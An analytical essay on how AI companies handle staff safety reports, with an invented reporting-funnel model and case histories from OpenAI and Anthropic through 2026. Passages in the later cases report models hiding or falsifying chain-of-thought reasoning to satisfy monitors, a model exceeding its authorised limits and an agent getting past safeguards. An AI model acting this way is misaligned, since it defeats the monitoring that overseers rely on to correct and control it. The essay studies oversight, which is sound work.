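The tester needs a reply partly so that she can judge the repair herself. She might notice, for example, that engineers had tested six-hour jobs but not the ten-hour jobs that some customers run. A reply also affects whether people report next time. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 34 of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. A quarter of the sample gave futility as a reason, slightly more than the share who mentioned punishment. The sample was small, but the findings suggest that protection from retaliation removes only one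 cause of silence.

A larger survey had similar results. *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans and colleagues, 2006) asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses at Australian hospitals why staff didn't report incidents. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses mentioned. Their answers don't prove that better feedback would have led to more reports, since people may prefer to blame the system for their own silence. But replying to a report takes little effort, and a developer could easily test whether it helps.

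Some replies must leave out details, because OpenAI can't reveal every disciplinary decision about a colleague and a security repair may have to stay secret. OpenAI could still tell the tester whether engineers confirmed the fault, what they changed and how the monitor performed afterwards. If managers accepted the risk instead, they could tell her who made the decision and why.

Limits on how a company uses reports have the least direct evidence behind them. OpenAI shares the information in a report only with people who need to know it, but this doesn't restrict what they may do with it. In the 2026 index, none of the nine companies got any marks for rules on how long they keep reports before deleting them. Staff who fear that the company will extract their knowledge would also want a written promise about what it may use their reports for.

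### Why another hotline may change little

Reporting is only one of several steps between a hazard and its repair. If any step fails, the hazard remains. The chance of a repair is therefore the product of the chances at each step:

chance noticed × chance reported × chance investigated × chance managers decide to fix it × chance the repair works

The figures in the table are invented. Suppose a developer's products contain 500 hazards in a year, all serious enough that an independent expert would want them fixed. Each chance after the first applies only to hazards that got through the previous steps.

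| Step | Chance of success | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the hazard | 60% | 300 |
| Someone reports it | 50% | 150 |
| The company investigates | 80% | 120 |
| Managers decide to fix it | 30% | 36 |
| The repair works | 70% | 25 |

The company repairs about 5% of the hazards, even though staff report half of those they notice and the company investigates most reports. The weakest step is the managers' decision, where 84 confirmed hazards go no further.

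Now the company adds a hotline, which raises the chance of a report from 50% to 60%. Staff report 180 hazards instead of 150, and successful repairs rise from 25 to 30. If the company had instead persuaded managers to fix 60% of confirmed hazards, up from 30%, it would have made 50 repairs. Raising the managers' rate by only ten percentage points, to 40%, would give about 34 repairs because theirs is the weakest step. Ten more points at any other step would give 28 to 30.

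A hotline may not achieve even that small gain, because the calculation assumes that the company investigates 80% of reports however many it receives. If its investigators can handle only 120 cases a year, the extra 30 reports wait in the queue and the company still repairs 25 hazards.

The hotline could even lead to fewer repairs. Suppose it also brings in 120 minor complaints, and nobody can tell which reports are serious until an investigator has looked into them. The investigators now have 300 reports and time for 120, so each report has a 40% chance of being investigated. They look into 72 of the 180 serious hazards, managers decide to fix about 22, and 15 repairs work, which is ten fewer than before even though the company receives more reports. Hiring more investigators would help, and so would an engineer who could quickly pick out the serious cases.

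A hotline would be the best investment for some companies, such as one that fixed nearly every hazard it heard about but whose staff reported only 5% of those they noticed because they feared their managers. A developer therefore needs to know its own rates before deciding what to improve. It can get the last three from case files and repeated tests if it keeps proper records, and an audit of logs could help it estimate the first two.

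It should also calculate the rates separately for each kind of hazard. An average of 30% might mean that managers fix most problems that take an afternoon and almost none that would delay a launch. More reports would then lead mainly to more small repairs. If the tester's repair would delay the launch, her report might have much less than a 30% chance of getting the problem fixed.

The steps also affect each other. If staff see managers ignore confirmed hazards, fewer may report the next one. Suppose this lowers the chance of a report from 50% to 40% and nothing else changes. The company would then repair only 20 hazards the following year. If managers instead fixed 60% of confirmed hazards, and staff responded by reporting 60% of the hazards they noticed, the company would repair about 60, provided it had enough investigators for the extra cases.

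## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns

Frontier developers don't publish the outcomes of staff reports, so outsiders learn about individual cases, usually from people who resigned, lost their jobs or spoke to reporters anonymously. Most known cases come from OpenAI.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity, a share in the company's future profits that they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement within 60 days promising never to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal this promise. OpenAI could bar anyone who refused to sign from the occasional sales at which staff turned equity into cash.

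Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which left him free to talk about its terms. The news site Vox published them in May. Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause allowing OpenAI to cancel former staff's equity and that the company had never used it, but his signature was on company documents that Vox obtained soon afterwards. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity, worth nearly $2 million.

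Few later cases are as clear as this one, because outsiders could read the contract and OpenAI confirmed the change. But the change followed press coverage, and no hotline or board contact is known to have contributed.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the same agreements. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any award for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures. No penalty has been publicly reported, so the complaint remains an allegation.

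Senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, raised the exit terms in another letter. According to CapEdge, Altman had announced about a week earlier that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity.

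Others left without a dispute over equity. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI, about 16 remained. He didn't think anyone had organised the departures, and described people "individually giving up". His count doesn't show why each of them left.

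OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. According to his account, as summarised in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI had to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI said it dismissed him over a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his reply that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI has also said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Even if that is true, going to the board may still have failed him, because by his account the company penalised him for it.

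His worry about security was reasonable, whatever the reason for his dismissal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had been raising such concerns with leaders and directors since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could also see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

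### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among them. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and asked them to accept four principles.

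| What the letter asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts against criticising the company over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Met at OpenAI, by its own account. Google DeepMind was still only looking to amend its lifetime clause |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, open to former staff | Partly met. Large developers in California must offer an anonymous internal channel, but it need not reach an independent body or accept former staff |
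| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Disputed, especially since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Apparently accepted by no frontier developer, though EU law protects some disclosures to the press |

Some of these changes began before the letter. OpenAI had opened its hotline in April 2024 and began dropping the exit terms in May. The signatories may have had more influence on legislation, since they complained that staff who report dangers that break no law lack protection, and SB 53 and Grassley's bill both address this.

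Platformer criticised the letter's signatories for giving few details. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had seen a dangerous model or expected one. But by saying more, the signatories might have broken the confidentiality agreements they were objecting to. The letter proposed rules for future warnings and did not report a particular hazard, so it can't count as a safety report that a company ignored.

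### A safety executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that in the weeks before, she had objected to the risky launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

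Both accounts fit the same dates. A dismissal soon after an objection is a warning sign, but safety executives object to launches as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection. An outsider would need to know who complained about her and when, whether the investigator answered to anyone who wanted the launch, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. None of this is public. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation is itself a message to remaining staff. That would be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because her colleagues can't check it either.

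### The warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026, the New York Times reported a more revealing case, in an article DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

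This is the real case closest to the tester's story. The employees reported a specific weakness to people with the authority to fix it before anyone outside was harmed. The evidence is better than usual because the newspaper saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every concern seriously and had internal channels for safety issues, but recognised "a need to move faster".

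Better monitoring might have helped. On 29 October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, and an alarm can only help prevent a breach if someone acts on it. The two employees may also have had different safeguards in mind.

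Executives may have ignored staff concerns because they wanted to silence criticism or because the company was bad at handling warnings of any kind. The treatment of outsiders points towards the second explanation. Patrick Wardle, a security analyst, told the newspaper that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT sat in OpenAI's official programme for such reports, and reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. He had trouble getting an answer even though he was not challenging a launch.

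The warnings stayed inside the company for months, as critics of internal channels would expect. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the attack, the company replied on 31 August by directing him to a conference talk, a blog post and several reports, according to his office. Casar and his colleagues later complained that the reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, which they learned about from the press.

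### Three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor can read this text and may catch a model planning something forbidden. The paper urged developers to keep this monitoring possible, and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote it.

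By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were worried about new AI designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

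OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the Hugging Face incident, but people at the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to withhold intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its findings in late August. Wang had signed the summer's letter on pacing AI development, and the researchers credit her with coining the term.

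On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. On 1 October OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

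| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details | Signal was not an approved app, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
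| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they recommended OpenAI keep its commitment to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers.

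OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. They agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. They also said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

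### Weighing the two accounts

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The researchers have given detailed public accounts, but they say OpenAI did not put its reasons in writing. OpenAI has not identified the information it says they mishandled, the dates or the rules they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. This usually protects employees too, but it is a weaker reason once they have publicly asked for specifics, and protecting trade secrets is a better one. Neither side can use the disappearing messages to prove or disprove a leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

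Some facts favour the researchers. All three had pressed the company on safety, and two had worked closely with outsiders whose findings embarrassed it. The explanation Wang reports is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that her access was not a problem. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) stress the timing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September, and two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors. That sequence looks bad for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive because the leak investigation had started before the accord.

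Other facts favour OpenAI. It had a leak to investigate, and disappearing private messages would worry most companies in that position. Pachocki said publicly that he shared the fear of unmonitorable models, and he kept his job. Anthropic, which promised METR broad access that autumn, also told its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. So a company can support outside evaluation and still have good reason to enforce limits on it.

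Balesni raises a third possibility in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, where he says part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case, the dismissals would be unfair but not retaliatory. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare how OpenAI treated the three researchers with how it treated other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders on commercial matters. OpenAI's explanation would look like a pretext if those employees kept their jobs, but the researchers' case would be much weaker if they were dismissed too.

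The motive matters less to current OpenAI staff than it does in court. They must decide whether to speak to an evaluator without knowing which rule their colleagues broke. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. He wants written rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also protect trade secrets.

No lawsuit appears to have followed. SB 53 might cover concerns that the three raised with managers, but it does not protect disclosures to METR. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what information the three had shared, why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply appears to have become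 public. As members of the minority party, they could not force OpenAI to answer, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once they control the House in January.

The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR has not come true. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find them unacceptable.

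Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, they can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo could therefore use an employee's warning to decide where to look, but the warning might never reach the public in the employee's own words. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the auditors anything.

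### Resigning, and talking to reporters

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. He was 27 and relatively junior. The Wall Street Journal connects his decision to METR's report on Hugging Face, which he called a "holy s—" moment. Within days, Amodei and Altman called for slower development.

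Coxon's warning spread partly because Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, backed it. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at under 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for avoiding dangerous superintelligence. He later clarified that Anthropic considered the risk from its current models low. Anthropic responded that it had always been open about the risks and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Hubinger apparently kept his job, so an employee can sometimes criticise a developer's central strategy in public without being dismissed. But he is senior, and the company's chief executive partly shares his opinion. Giving such an opinion also tests a developer's tolerance much less than revealing an internal test result would.

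People who resign, such as Coxon or David Robinson at OpenAI, can draw attention to a danger, but they lose access to the models, so they can't check whether the company's response works. Someone who stays and speaks anonymously keeps that access, although readers have less reason to trust what they say.

In November, more than two dozen people spoke anonymously to Axios for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). They said that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some said that models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning to satisfy monitors. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

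The number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. But the two companies employ thousands of people and Axios did not survey them, so it is unclear what share of the staff agree with the sources. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests. But the companies' replies give the report some support. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

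Staff reports are more important when a company never releases a model, because only employees and a few invited assessors can observe it.

### Did staff stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model. This is the most promising case for the view that staff reports can change a launch, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

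These explanations are compatible because researchers run the tests. A tester who reports a bad result is doing her assigned work and also making a safety report. It is unknown whether the result would have stopped the launch if nobody had argued for stopping it.

OpenAI's earlier decisions offer a rough comparison. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, executives set aside two employees' worries about monitoring because they wanted to release models on time. In early September the company released GPT-6 Astra, although, as Koch notes, it reported in its own documentation that the model was harder to monitor. By the end of that month, an agent had got past new safeguards, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and Congress and the press were asking questions. Staff had worried about safety throughout, and the biggest change was that executives now had more to lose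 by ignoring them.

The tests probably gave OpenAI enough reason to shelve the model in the circumstances of late September. No public evidence shows that a hotline report, a petition or a threat to resign decided the matter. Staff may still have influenced the decision earlier, by insisting on a difficult test or refusing to explain away a bad result. OpenAI's records could show how much influence they had. The tests alone might explain the decision if the model breached a limit the company had set in advance. If it stayed within every formal limit and executives still withdrew it after researchers objected, the researchers' judgement decided the outcome.

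### Concerns that leave no trace

The GPT-6.1 decision became public because OpenAI had to explain a missing product. A warning that a manager accepts and an engineer fixes leaves no public record, which is why the collective actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied consisted almost entirely of failures. The known cases at AI developers have the same bias.

This can badly distort the public's view of how developers handle concerns. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 safety concerns a year. The first handles 100 badly and the second 400. The public hears about one in ten of the badly handled concerns, but only one in 300 of the others.

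| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns handled badly | 100 | 400 |
| Of those, publicly known | 10 | 40 |
| Concerns handled well | 900 | 600 |
| Of those, publicly known | 3 | 2 |
| Share of all concerns handled badly | 10% | 40% |
| Share of known concerns handled badly | 77% | 95% |

Someone who read only the news would think both companies usually handled concerns badly. The number of stories is also an unreliable guide to a company's conduct. If reporters became three times as likely to hear of a badly handled concern at the first company, the number of stories about it would rise from 10 to 30 even if the company behaved no differently. Press interest in AI safety grew enormously after July 2026, so some of that autumn's cases may reflect more coverage rather than worse treatment.

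The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI's share of the known cases may mean that it treats staff worse, as Kokotajlo's criticism suggests, though he told The New York Times that other companies were not much better. It may also mean that OpenAI's staff talk to reporters more. A company may have no public disputes because its managers are excellent or because its employees are afraid to speak out.

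Campaigners can select cases in the other direction. Wiblin calls the record of staff, journalists and advocates in pressuring AI companies "pretty remarkable" given their modest effort. But failed campaigns are easier to forget than successful ones, and a company that gives way might have changed course anyway.

The cases are still useful despite how they were selected. One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something never happens, and the emails seen by The New York Times disprove any claim that a specific, early warning to top executives is enough. Some evidence also hardly depends on which cases became famous. OpenAI's exit terms, for example, applied to departing staff in general, so they reveal a company practice, not just one person's bad luck.

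The best evidence for internal reporting in these cases is that employees noticed weak monitoring before it led to harm. There is much less evidence that a report can change a decision when nobody outside the company is watching. Critics can point to warnings that stayed inside the company and to people who lost their jobs after working with outsiders. But the staff complain mainly that managers ignored or punished them, not that the company took their know-how. OpenAI endorsed the three researchers' recommendations after dismissing them, but it had already worked on monitoring for years, so this isn't clear evidence that it extracted their knowledge.

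An outside auditor could avoid much of the selection problem by drawing 50 past concerns at random from a company's files and judging how managers had handled each one. At the first developer in the example, the auditor would find about 5 of the 50 handled badly, which would suggest a true failure rate between 3% and 22%. At the second, the auditor would find about 20, suggesting a rate between 26% and 55%. That is precise enough to tell the two companies apart, though the audit would miss every concern that staff had kept to themselves. OpenAI's new assessors are starting with its models and safeguards, and none is known to be checking what managers did with past warnings.
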